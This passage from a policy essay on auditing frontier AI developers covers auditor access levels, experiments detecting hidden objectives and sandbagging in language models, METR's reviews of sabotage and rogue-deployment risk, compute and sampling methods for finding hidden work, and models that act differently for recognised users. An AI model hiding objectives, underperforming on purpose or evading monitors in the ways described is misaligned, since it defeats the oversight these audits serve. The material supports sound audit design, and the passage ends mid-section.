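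Critics of long audit lists would limit the audit to catastrophic risk, and perhaps to three items: danger evaluations, misuse safeguards and the security of the weights. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance fits this view fairly well, although it covers only outside assessments of models, not company-wide audits. It ties assessments to extreme risks and would vary their depth by model. A limited check of the developer's own work may be enough for a model far below any danger threshold, while a model near one might also need independent tests.

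The critics are right about which harms to cover. A first mandate should be limited to catastrophic risk, because an auditor who has to assess both bioweapons and loneliness will need two very different teams and will probably do one of the jobs badly. This limit would shorten every item on the list. For example, the planted customers would ask about weapons and large cyberattacks, but not about spam or fake reviews.

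It wouldn't remove many items, though. A catastrophe could start with an unlisted model, an insider or an overruled safety officer, and an auditor who checks only the three short-list items would miss all of these. Even the decision to check a developer less strictly because its models are far below the threshold depends on knowing that it has declared all of them.

A better way to save effort is to vary the depth of the checks. For a small developer with weak models, the auditor might fully check the inventory and computing power each year and briefly check the other eight items. If the auditor found an undeclared model, it would check those eight fully too.

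### The list at Larkfield

Larkfield, the hypothetical developer where one team secretly runs the internal model for an outside client, would do well on most of the list. Its register includes all four models, though the team's version, which has the safeguards off, should have had its own entry. The public models match their approved fingerprints and pass their danger tests, and their filters hold up against the hired attackers. The abuse team catches most of the planted customers but never sees the real client, who has no customer account.

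The auditor wouldn't learn anything about the client from the staged theft, because the weights haven't left the building. The incident register has no relevant entry because nobody raised an alert. Nobody overruled the safety officer, since the team never asked for permission.

The check on insiders would come close to revealing what the team was doing. A planted insider could run the internal model without safeguards for a week, and the auditor would learn that Larkfield can't detect this. That is a serious finding, but it only shows what someone could do. If the team had also switched off its logs, the auditor would see no sign of what the team had done.

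The check on computing power is the one that would expose the client. The team can turn off a filter or a log, but it still has to run the model on chips, which use electricity and send answers over the network. By comparing that activity with the declared jobs, the auditor would find the team, and could then use the network records to trace the client.

The team could make this harder by booking its work under a declared project. The totals would then agree, and the auditor would find the client only by opening that job and noticing that it was unrelated to the project.

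## The access an auditor needs

An auditor with an ordinary customer account could never find Larkfield's secret client, because it can test only the public models, which are fine. A mandate therefore has to grant powers that fit the question the auditor must answer.

### Seeing outputs and seeing inside

Most outside testers have had "black-box" access, which means that they send a model questions and read its answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, made the argument against relying on it that later proposals build on. They distinguish it from three deeper kinds:

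- **Grey-box access** adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word.
- **White-box access** opens the whole model, including its weights, and lets the auditor fine-tune it (train it a little further).
- **Outside-the-box access** covers how the company built and uses the model, including its code, training data and internal test results.

A black-box auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible questions, and has to guess which ones matter. If the product refuses a dangerous request, the auditor can't tell whether the model is safe or a filter is blocking its dangerous answers. With white-box access, the auditor can calculate which inputs are most likely to break the model's defences, and can fine-tune it to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show.

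Companies have resisted this. Casper and colleagues quote Google telling the European Union in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system than access to its source code. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box testing, because such testing examines the system's real behaviour, works on any kind of model and carries fewer risks for the company. But the paper treats black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit, so the dispute is about how much more access auditors should have.

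### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine access with time and methods in their AI Assurance Levels. Each level includes the access of the levels below it.

| | AAL-1 | AAL-2 | AAL-3 | AAL-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months, at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access to models | Black-box, for several versions, with raw reasoning and with filters on or off | Grey-box, with all safeguards removable; samples of logs; computing records | White-box, for all models; training data; computing records with cryptographic proof of origin | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure |
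| Access to the company | Written statements, organisation chart, key staff | Safety documents, decision records, past incidents, staff in several departments | Any system, process or decision; internal messages about safety | Short-notice inspections and interviews by several independent teams |
| Methods | Private danger tests, limited attacks on safeguards, document review | Repeating some company tests, extensive attacks, matching tested models to deployed ones | Automated monitoring, study of models' internals, review of major decisions as they happen | Hardware checks, surprise visits, whistleblower bounties, attacks on the monitoring itself |
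| Can detect | Dangers that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Negligence, cherry-picked results, gaps between policy and practice | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden jobs |
| Can't detect | Any intentional concealment; undisclosed systems | Long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs | Sabotaged monitoring tools; collusion among several parties | Entirely new methods of evasion |
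| Estimated cost | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 | Available | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They call their cost estimates very uncertain, but money is probably not the main obstacle to deeper audits of the companies that Illinois will require to be audited. The smallest of these companies has revenue of about $500 million. An AAL-1 audit would cost it at most 0.12% of that, and an audit at $5 million a year would cost 1%.

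They also call AAL-1 "limited assurance", a term that already has a different meaning in the international standard for such audits. They concede that work at this level wouldn't qualify as an audit in some other fields. A legislator who writes "limited assurance" into a law should specify which meaning applies.

### Asking for more than the access allows

An AAL-1 auditor can't detect intentional concealment. No honest auditor can fulfil a mandate to determine whether a company is hiding anything with only three weeks and a connection to one model. A careful firm would decline the job, but a less careful one would run its tests and report that it "found no evidence of undisclosed activity", which would be true of almost any company, including Larkfield.

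Compliance needs at least AAL-2, because an AAL-1 auditor can compare a company's policies with its documents but not with what its staff do. An adequacy assessment also needs AAL-2, preferably with white-box access for the danger tests. Substantive detection needs at least AAL-3, and even that would cover only part of the job. Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for AAL-3 rules out hidden training runs above an agreed size, but Larkfield's team is running an existing model with the safeguards off, not training one. Brundage and colleagues list "shadow systems with safeguards removed" among the things an AAL-4 auditor could find.

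They consider AAL-4 infeasible today, so a legislator can't yet require any auditor to guarantee that it would find Larkfield's client. But a mandate can require some of a level's measures without the rest. Surprise visits and whistleblower bounties appear only at AAL-4, yet neither depends on new technology. A mandate can add both to an AAL-2 audit to give the auditor a fair chance of finding the client, as long as the audit report doesn't claim AAL-4 assurance.

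### Experiments with hidden behaviour

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Samuel Marks and colleagues in 2025, is the best-known test of whether access matters. They trained a model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The resulting model had a hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models, which it pursued by exploiting the flaws described in the documents, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong.

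Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three could examine its weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it questions. Only the three teams with deeper access found the objective, using searches of the training data, trick questions and tools for reading the model's internal activity.

Four teams are a small sample, and the winners had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which of the two they needed. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR was not surprised that auditors, especially ones with the training data, could catch behaviour so broad and easy to trigger, and it doubted that the result shows much about rarer or subtler problems.

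A larger test was less favourable to white-box access. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a preference for Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making up to ten guesses each time.

With chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool, a black-box method in which a helper model wrote many varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the model's internals raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but did slightly worse than chat alone on models with the stronger training against confession.

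These results don't mean that auditors can do without white-box access. The agent often made poor use of its tools. In two-thirds of the runs where it had a basic version of text completion, for example, it never used it. In another case, the model being audited cheated on programming tests. Readings from inside the model came close to revealing this by pointing to competitive programming, but the agent went on to ask generic questions about puzzles. A skilled human might have followed the clue.

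The winning black-box tools also relied on access that many customers don't have. They had the model continue raw text outside the chat format, write the user's next message, or begin its reply with words that the auditor chose. A mandate that promises only "access to the model" might not include any of these.

### Models that hide what they can do

Access matters in a different way when a model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the question contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting quirks, such as overusing double negatives.

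A second team had 160 working hours to find the cheats by questioning the models and reading their internal activity. It classified one model out of five correctly, missing one cheat and labeling all three honest models as cheats. It then got another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune the models, and classified two correctly, fewer than the two and a half that random guessing would average.

Fine-tuning was far more useful than that score suggests. Training on a single worked example restored the full performance of both models that were deliberately underperforming. The team still struggled to identify them because honest models sometimes improved too. But an auditor checking whether a model could help build a weapon needs to know what it can do, and often doesn't need to know whether it was underperforming on purpose. The mandate should therefore let the auditor fine-tune a model before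 testing it for dangerous abilities. Taylor and colleagues warn, however, that models with a password may be easier to unlock than models that underperform to serve their own goals.

Raw reasoning, the text that many models write before they answer, is easier for a company to share. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested auditing tools on medical models with planted biases. Black-box auditors did much better when a model's reasoning openly used the bias (a correlation of 0.79) than when the model acted on the bias without writing it down.

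If a regulator can't get everything, the right to fine-tune, the training data and the raw reasoning look like better first requests than tools for reading a model's internals. That order could change quickly as the tools improve. Also, these experiments tested models, but Larkfield's problem is with its staff.

### What METR has received

METR has probably had more access to frontier developers than any other private reviewer that reports publicly. Its main exercises since 2025 have become steadily deeper:

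| Exercise | What METR received | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sabotage report, August–October 2025 | Unredacted report, an internal review of it, sample test data, written answers, one staff interview | METR couldn't verify estimates of how much computing went into training |
| Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Unredacted report, an internal review of it, answers to more than two dozen questions | Much of the private evidence was Anthropic's own answers |
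| Risks from internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February–March 2026 | Each company's most capable internal models, raw reasoning, private information about use and monitoring | Companies could redact, or withdraw without anyone saying so |
| Pace of progress at Anthropic, August–October 2026 | About 11 weeks of internal data, scores of unreleased models, staff interviews | Anthropic redacted some of the most important findings |

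An auditor should be able to ask follow-up questions, and the first exercise shows why. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was about whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thoughts. Anthropic at first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

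Private information sometimes made METR more worried and sometimes less. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic disclosed flaws in one experiment on covert sabotage, and that the model's true score was probably lower than the published one. METR became slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected problems. It dropped or downgraded several other objections after seeing more evidence. The extra access did not overturn Anthropic's main conclusion, that the risk was very low, in either review.

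Hands-on access was more productive. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Nobody could have found them by reading Anthropic's description of the monitoring.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered four companies and concluded that their internal agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it very hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the final text, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements. METR acknowledges that any company could have left midway for any reason without the public learning of it. METR also held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor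 particularly relevant, and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

METR's autumn study is the best evidence that internal data can change the answer to a question. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump. The scores of unreleased models make that argument very hard to defend.

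In 2026, METR and Redwood Research also investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

The companies granted all this access voluntarily, and the industry's guidance assumes that they will keep that choice. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes developers as bringing in assessors at the "times and depths" most likely to produce useful results. That is reasonable for a company that wants help with its own tests, but in a compulsory audit it would let the company decide how closely auditors look.

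### Are the readiness dates holding?

The early to mid-2026 date for AAL-2 has been only partly met. METR's autumn study lasted months and drew on staff interviews and internal data, all of which are features of AAL-2. But it measured how fast Anthropic was progressing, whereas an AAL-2 auditor would also repeat a sample of the company's safety tests, examine its computing records and confirm that customers are using the models it examined. In late 2026 such an audit looks possible at a willing company, but it isn't yet a service that a regulator can simply order.

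AAL-3 looks very unlikely by early 2027, a date Brundage and colleagues made conditional on large investments starting soon. It requires engagements of several years, continuous monitoring, and payment from someone other than the company. Early 2027 is only weeks away, and the most intrusive exercises so far have lasted a few months. AAL-4 by late 2027 is even less likely, although AI systems that write most of the leading companies' code may also speed up work on the monitoring tools.

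Auditors are short of researchers as well as tools. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has complained that the organization can't hire enough of them, according to Business Standard. The first Illinois audits are due in 2028, and their drafters can reasonably plan for AAL-2 with a few powers from higher levels.

### Talking to staff

In 2025 METR wanted to interview Anthropic employees who hadn't seen the company's written answers, to check whether they would independently give the same answers. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had done only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistency, but one interview is a weak test of whether employees' answers match the company's.

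The mandate should let the auditor choose whom to interview from a full staff list, including contractors and people who left in the past year. The company should have to free up their time within a few days. Managers shouldn't attend or learn who took part. Companies will want their lawyers in the room, and some employees will want legal advice, so a fair compromise is to let employees bring their own lawyer but exclude the company's. The mandate should state the right to interview explicitly, since a statute that offers only "materials", as the Illinois act does, leaves room to argue that interviews aren't covered.

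An auditor also needs to hear from people it didn't think to ask. METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about its 2025 report, and Anthropic said it had received no reports of policy breaches related to sabotage risk. That answer covers only complaints that reached the company. An engineer who fears retaliation is more likely to contact someone outside it, so the auditor needs its own channel for reports, and the law must ban retaliation against anyone who uses it.

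Brundage and colleagues propose adding bounties for people who reveal theft or unaccounted computing. An engineer who exposes Larkfield's secret client may never work in the industry again, and a reward would offset some of that loss. But bounties could attract weak claims, or tempt someone to wait until a small problem grows and earns a larger reward. The regulator could limit both effects by paying only for information that the auditor confirms, and paying less for information that the person knowingly reported late.

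### Surprise visits and wider searches

Brundage and colleagues reserve regular unannounced inspections for AAL-4, which seems too cautious. European certifiers already have to make them at ordinary medical device factories. At an AI company, the auditor may not need to travel. It could choose a random moment, have the system save a list of every job then running, and give the company until the next evening to explain 20 of them. Physical visits are still useful for counting chips and checking that nobody has added equipment, but the auditor could make one or two a year and run the remote checks every month.

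The right to widen an audit is harder to draft. At AAL-3 the auditor may examine any area of concern, so a company could reasonably fear an unlimited search at its own expense. If the scope is fixed, however, an auditor who finds an unexplained server cannot investigate it. One solution is to widen the scope automatically when a red flag on the mandate's list appears, adding up to perhaps 30 working days, and to require the regulator's consent for anything longer. Brundage and colleagues recommend quick independent mediation when the two sides disagree. The company should have to preserve the evidence in the meantime.

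### Protecting the company's secrets

Companies reasonably object that deep access is a security risk, because an auditor could leak the weights or take secrets to a rival. The Frontier Model Forum adds that an outsider sometimes can't repeat a test without learning sensitive techniques or using infrastructure that the company can't safely share.

On-site review deals with much of the problem without new technology. The auditor works on the company's premises, or on a monitored laptop that the company supplies, and takes no files away. But the company can see what the auditor reads and guess what the auditor will ask for next, so the auditor should keep its plans, interview notes and unused test questions on its own equipment.

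Some secrets are too sensitive to share with the whole audit team. Companies negotiating a merger have a similar problem, because they may need to compare prices while they still compete. They use a "clean team", a few people who see the confidential figures, report only their conclusions, and stay out of decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict. An AI auditor could let two people study the training methods and have them tell their colleagues only whether the safety claims hold up. The colleagues would have to trust those two, so the pair should come from different organisations.

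For the model itself, Casper and colleagues suggest "de facto white-box" access. The auditor sends its analysis to the company's computers, which run it on the model and return the results. The auditor can fine-tune the model and study its internal activity but cannot copy the weights. Most of the white-box methods described above would work this way. Managed access in chemical weapons inspections is also meant to let inspectors verify a claim without learning the secrets behind it.

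A secure enclave also protects the auditor. It is a sealed part of a processor in which a program can run without the machine's owner seeing the data. The company supplies its private model, the auditor supplies its private test questions, and each side sees only the result, so the company can't train its model on the questions. According to Brundage and colleagues, the software group OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia's H100 chips, but only with small systems that weren't in real use. A mandate could allow enclaves but shouldn't depend on them yet.

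### Secrets in the published report

These methods let an auditor see more, but they don't necessarily let it show more to the readers of its report. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research calls it "evidence-laundering" when a report's conclusion depends on facts that the report doesn't state, though he doesn't mean the term as an insult. METR's autumn study relied on unstated facts on a large scale. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too. He accepted that the redactions made it "harder for others to check METR's work", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

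METR has developed a useful partial remedy by judging the redactions publicly. In its March 2026 review, it examined all five redactions in Anthropic's report. It asked what kind of information each one hid, whether the stated reason was right, whether secrecy was worth the loss of openness, and whether the hidden text affected METR's own disagreements with the report. It found the redactions reasonable on the whole, but it would have labelled one differently and thought Anthropic could have released part of another.

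A company can avoid a review of its redactions by leaving the information out of its report from the start. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had no specific redactions to assess, yet the report under review relied heavily on private evidence, including internal tests. Under the mandate, the auditor should identify important omissions as well as redactions, and a regulator who can check the reasoning should receive the full version.

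### When the company refuses access

The standard ISA 705 covers what financial auditors do when evidence is missing. If management restricts the audit, the auditor first asks it to lift the restriction, then tells the board and looks for other evidence. If the evidence is still missing and the gap could matter to one part of the accounts, the auditor gives a "qualified" opinion, which approves the accounts except for that part. If the gap could undermine the accounts as a whole, the auditor resigns or gives no opinion.

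Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without good reason, and cite ISA 705 and its American counterpart as precedents. This goes further than ISA 705, under which an auditor who is refused access withholds approval. A financial auditor needs evidence that the accounts are wrong to give an "adverse" opinion.

Shlegeris describes a dilemma for assessors with limited access. If an assessor makes its best guess about what it couldn't see, a company that is doing worse than people expect benefits from hiding that. If the assessor assumes the worst, nobody can take its ratings at face value, and companies can easily discredit them. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers on safety, initially gave Google a poor mark for security because Google had disclosed little. Some people at Google DeepMind then said they found the ratings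 less credible.

A mandate can avoid most of this dilemma by separating the auditor's finding from the penalty. The auditor would report what it requested, what the company refused, what reason the company gave, and which conclusions the auditor therefore can't reach. It wouldn't have to claim that the company was hiding something. The regulator would treat an unjustified refusal as a violation in itself. Similarly, nuclear inspectors can report that they are "not able to verify" without proving that anyone took the material.

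Suppose Larkfield hands over everything except three weeks of network records. The auditor could still reach a conclusion about Larkfield's danger tests and release approvals, but would have to withhold one about computing power and insider use, because the missing records might be the only evidence of the client. If Larkfield explained that the records involved classified work for a government, the regulator could send an auditor with the right clearance. If Larkfield had no good reason, the fine for refusing would have to be larger than the fine for whatever the records might reveal, or a company with something to hide would refuse and pay the smaller fine.

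## How much checking is enough

Larkfield, the hypothetical developer with a secret client, records about 10,000 computing jobs a month, too many for an auditor to examine them all closely. If the mandate only requires the auditor to "detect diversion", the auditor decides how many to examine, and nobody can later show that it examined too few.

Nuclear inspectors decide how much checking is enough by setting an amount of material, a deadline and a probability of detection in advance. An AI auditor's mandate can similarly specify how much undeclared activity the auditor must be able to detect, how soon and with what probability. It also needs to limit false alarms, because otherwise an auditor could meet the detection target by accusing every company.

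### Sampling the job records

The auditor can pick job records at random and compare each one with the chips' logs to see whether the job was what Larkfield declared. The IAEA has a formula for how many containers of nuclear material to check, and it works equally well for records:

n = N × (1 − (1 − P)^(1/d))

- N is the number of records in the ledger.
- d is the smallest number of false records that could hide the amount the auditor has to detect.
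- P is the chance the auditor wants of picking at least one false record.
- n is the number of records to check, rounded up.

The formula comes from the chance of missing every false record. If the auditor checks a tenth of the records, the chance of missing a single false record is 90%, and the chance of missing both of two is about 81% (0.9 × 0.9). In general, the chance of missing all d false records is about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to 1 − P and solving for n gives the formula. It is a good approximation. Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the exact method reduces the sample by at most three.

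To find d, the auditor divides the amount it has to detect by the size of an average record. Larkfield's 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour). If each of the 10,000 records covers an equal share, that is 7,200 chip-hours per record. Hiding 360,000 chip-hours, or 500 chips running all month, would then take at least 50 false records. For a 95% chance of detection, the auditor needs these samples:

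| Hidden work | False records (d) | Records to check (n) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 chips for a month | 50 | 582 |
| 50 chips for a month | 5 | About 4,510 |
| 10 chips for a month | 1 | 9,500 |

At half an hour per record, one person could check 582 records in about seven weeks, but 4,510 would take more than a year. If a legislator asks the auditor to find "any" undeclared job, the auditor would therefore have to check nearly everything.

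If all 582 sampled records are accurate, the auditor can say that it would probably have found at least one false record if the ledger had contained 50. If the ledger had contained only five, the sample would have had about a 26% chance of including one. A clean sample therefore doesn't allow the auditor to say it is 95% sure that the whole ledger is accurate.

### Ways to beat the sample

The formula assumes that jobs are similar in size, but real jobs vary enormously. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* examines this problem for nuclear material, where containers of the same type can hold different amounts. The problem is worse for computing, because a single training run can use more chip-hours than thousands of small tests, so one false record might hide it. The auditor should check every very large job and use the formula only for the rest.

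The formula also assumes that an auditor who picks a false record will recognise it. If auditors recognise only half of the false records they check, the chance that a sample of 582 will reveal at least one of 50 false records falls from 95% to about 77%. The auditor would have to double the sample to get back to 95%. Checking fewer records carefully can therefore be more useful than skimming many.

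A team hiding work could put it all in a few records, which the auditor probably won't pick, or add a little to hundreds of records, where each addition is too small to notice. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021) explain in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assumes anyone diverting nuclear material will choose the pattern that is hardest to detect, and reports the probability of detection for that worst case.

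They also consider a diverter who takes material from several categories at once. In their example of a uranium enrichment plant, which uses invented but realistic figures, the diverter's best plan was to take about a fifth of the goal amount from the depleted uranium and the rest from the enriched uranium. Inspectors had an 11% chance of catching this. An AI auditor who samples training, testing and customer service separately should likewise calculate the chance of catching a team that hides some work in each.

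Sampling the ledger cannot reveal a job that was never recorded. If Larkfield's team never entered its work in the ledger, the auditor could check all 10,000 records and find every one accurate. To test whether the ledger is complete, the auditor has to start with evidence from outside it, such as a busy chip or an electricity reading, and look for the matching record.

### Accounting for 72 million chip-hours

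The auditor can also test whether the developer has declared every job by adding up the computing the declared jobs used and comparing the total with what the chips could have done. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could prove that it hadn't trained a model above a legal threshold by verifying each job and showing that together the jobs used all of its capacity. In practice some chip time will remain unexplained, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a more modest argument for the developer to make, that too little unverified computing is left to carry out a violation.

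Suppose Larkfield's declared jobs, repairs and idle time explain 68.4 million of its 72 million chip-hours. The other 3.6 million, or 5%, are unexplained. If each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, the most that anyone could have done with that time is:

3,600,000 chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 4×10^14 = about 5×10^24 operations

This is about a twentieth of the usual legal threshold of 10^26 operations. The auditor can therefore rule out a hidden training run large enough to reach the threshold on these chips during that month, without knowing what the unexplained time was for.

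A team could still reach that amount by using the same 5% every month for about 19 months. The IAEA calls this "protracted diversion", as opposed to "abrupt" diversion in a single action. The auditor should keep a running total of the gaps, because a developer that passes every monthly check could still fail a check covering two years.

The same method is nearly useless against small jobs, which can include fine-tuning. By a common rule of thumb, fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model on 100 million tokens (word fragments) takes about 6×10^20 operations, or roughly 420 chip-hours. Larkfield's unexplained time would cover more than 8,000 such runs.

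Larkfield's team might be just as hard to detect. Running 300 chips for eight hours a night to serve its client would take 72,000 chip-hours a month, only 0.1% of the total. An auditor who accepted a 5% gap would miss it. But if those chips were in a cluster of 1,000 and the auditor checked that cluster's account separately, the team's work would be 10% of the cluster's capacity. Separate accounts for each cluster and each night are much better at revealing small jobs than one monthly total.

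The sums also depend on honest estimates of how much computing each job needs. If Larkfield declares that a job took 1,000 chips when 800 would have been enough, it can use the other 200 for something else and the totals will still match. The auditor should rerun parts of some jobs to check these estimates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests another kind of evidence, which doesn't depend on the job records. If the connections between groups of chips are too slow for a large training run, those chips can't have taken part in one.

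Finally, the accounts cover only the chips the auditor knows about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats the search for hidden data centres as a separate task. It also limits its methods to activities that use thousands of chips for several months, which is roughly the scale at which compute accounting works well.

### Sensors and their false alarms

Sensors could help auditors check whether a developer's chips did what the developer declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this with a current probe clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. Kimpson taught a detector to recognize the permitted activities, answering users' questions and idling, and had it flag everything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary work on the test day, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm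 in 8.8 hours.

One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if the observed rate held, sensors on all 100,000 of Larkfield's chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The auditor could react to fewer of these by responding only when many chips raise the alarm together, as they would during a large training run. But it would then be much less able to notice small runs.

A sensor can also fail without anyone noticing. The detector needs sample recordings of permitted work, and a dishonest developer could secretly train a model while the auditor is recording them. In Kimpson's experiment, adding 18 short stretches of training to the 340 recordings that set the alarm threshold caused the detector to miss one type of disguised training. It still caught undisguised training, so an auditor who tested it only with an obvious example would have thought it was working. The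 auditor should test it with disguised examples too.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a cheaper approach that uses one power meter for a whole data centre. Against the best disguise they found, the method missed up to 73% of training in five-minute observations but caught at least 87% of runs over a full day. The full-day false-alarm rate was 0.1% per run, which would mean about one false alarm every three years with daily checks. In small-scale tests, that disguise also roughly doubled to quadrupled the computing needed to train an equally good model. The power data were simulated, however, and other work with a similar rhythm can set off the alarm.

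Both methods look for hidden training. They probably wouldn't expose Larkfield's client, because the team is running a finished model, which looks like normal work.

### When almost every alert is wrong

False alarms are an even bigger problem in the search for abusive customers, because nearly all customers are innocent. Suppose Larkfield has a million customer sessions in a month and 100 of them are abusive. Its monitoring software flags 99% of abusive sessions and only 1% of ordinary ones, which sounds excellent. The results would be:

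| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 abusive sessions | 99 | 1 |
| 999,900 ordinary sessions | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alerts, about 1%, are genuine. If Larkfield banned everyone its software flagged, it would ban about 100 innocent customers for each abusive one (assuming one session each). If staff spent five minutes on each alert instead, they would need about 840 hours a month.

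The general formula, which *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses to score software that monitors language models, is:

share of alerts that are genuine = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of sessions that are abusive, s is the share of abusive sessions that the software flags, and f is the share of ordinary sessions that it flags. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, calculates how selective a flag must be for half of all alerts to be right. If 1% of cases are genuine, the flag must be 99 times as likely on a genuine case as on an innocent one. At Larkfield, where one session in 10,000 is abusive, it would have to be 9,999 times as likely.

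The software is still useful, since it caught 99 of the 100 abusive sessions and cut the number to review from a million to about 10,000. A second check that is equally accurate and makes independent errors would leave about 200 alerts, half of them genuine. But two programs that both react to the word "toxin" will make the same mistakes. The auditor should therefore measure the accuracy of the whole process, including the people who review the alerts.

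The auditor also has to find out where the 99% came from. Two ways to measure it are planting customers and reading a random sample of real sessions. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes a review in which clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations with a mental health chatbot and found six that mentioned suicide or self-harm. The chatbot had offered crisis resources in all six, so they found no failures.

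Finding no failures in a sample doesn't mean that there are none. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if a random sample of n cases contains no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. At Larkfield, 600 sessions with no abuse would put that limit at 0.5%, or 5,000 abusive sessions in a million. To show with the same confidence that there were no more than 100 in a million, the auditor would have to read 30,000 sessions and find no abuse.

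### Models that recognise the tester

All these calculations assume that an audit doesn't change what it measures. That is true of a false job record, but an AI model may behave differently when it is audited. In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce published evidence that models respond differently depending on who seems to be asking.

In the main experiment of *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can tell the model the user's email address. They gave Claude the same tasks under 280 user identities, including well-known AI researchers, unknown employees of the same organisations, celebrities and ordinary Americans. The tasks included grading answers, predicting Claude's own behaviour and handling potentially harmful requests.

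The average effects were small. With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would, and it reasoned more often before answering. The effects were much larger for some individuals. Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious when the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, and 14 points more likely when the user appeared to be the linguist Emily Bender. The researchers found no sign that anyone had sought special treatment, and think the differences arose by accident in training.

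They then compared how 24 models from six families treated Askell and ordinary users. Most became less confident and graded more harshly for her. Older models often mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, but the latest GPT and Claude models almost never did, even though their behaviour changed. An auditor who reads the reasoning for signs that the model has recognised someone will therefore usually find none.

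An auditor who asks 10,000 questions from an address at a well-known safety organisation will measure precisely how the model treats people from that organisation, but the model may treat other users differently, and a larger sample won't reveal that. The auditor would do better to ask the same questions under several identities, including ordinary ones with a normal account history, and publish any differences. Invented names aren't enough, because they can't reveal special treatment of a real person.

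Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors must find a way to sample a model when it doesn't think they are looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real use don't help anticipate new problems. Both are right, so a mandate should require both tests and samples of real use. Tests can reveal what a model might do in a situation that hasn't happened yet, and logs of real use can show whether it behaves as it did in the tests.

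An auditor who deliberately searches for failures shouldn't report the resulting failure rate as if it were the rate in ordinary use. Anthropic gives a similar warning about its own automated audits, which look for interesting failures and often use scenarios tailored to the models under test.

### Writing a detection goal

A goal for Larkfield's computing power could read:

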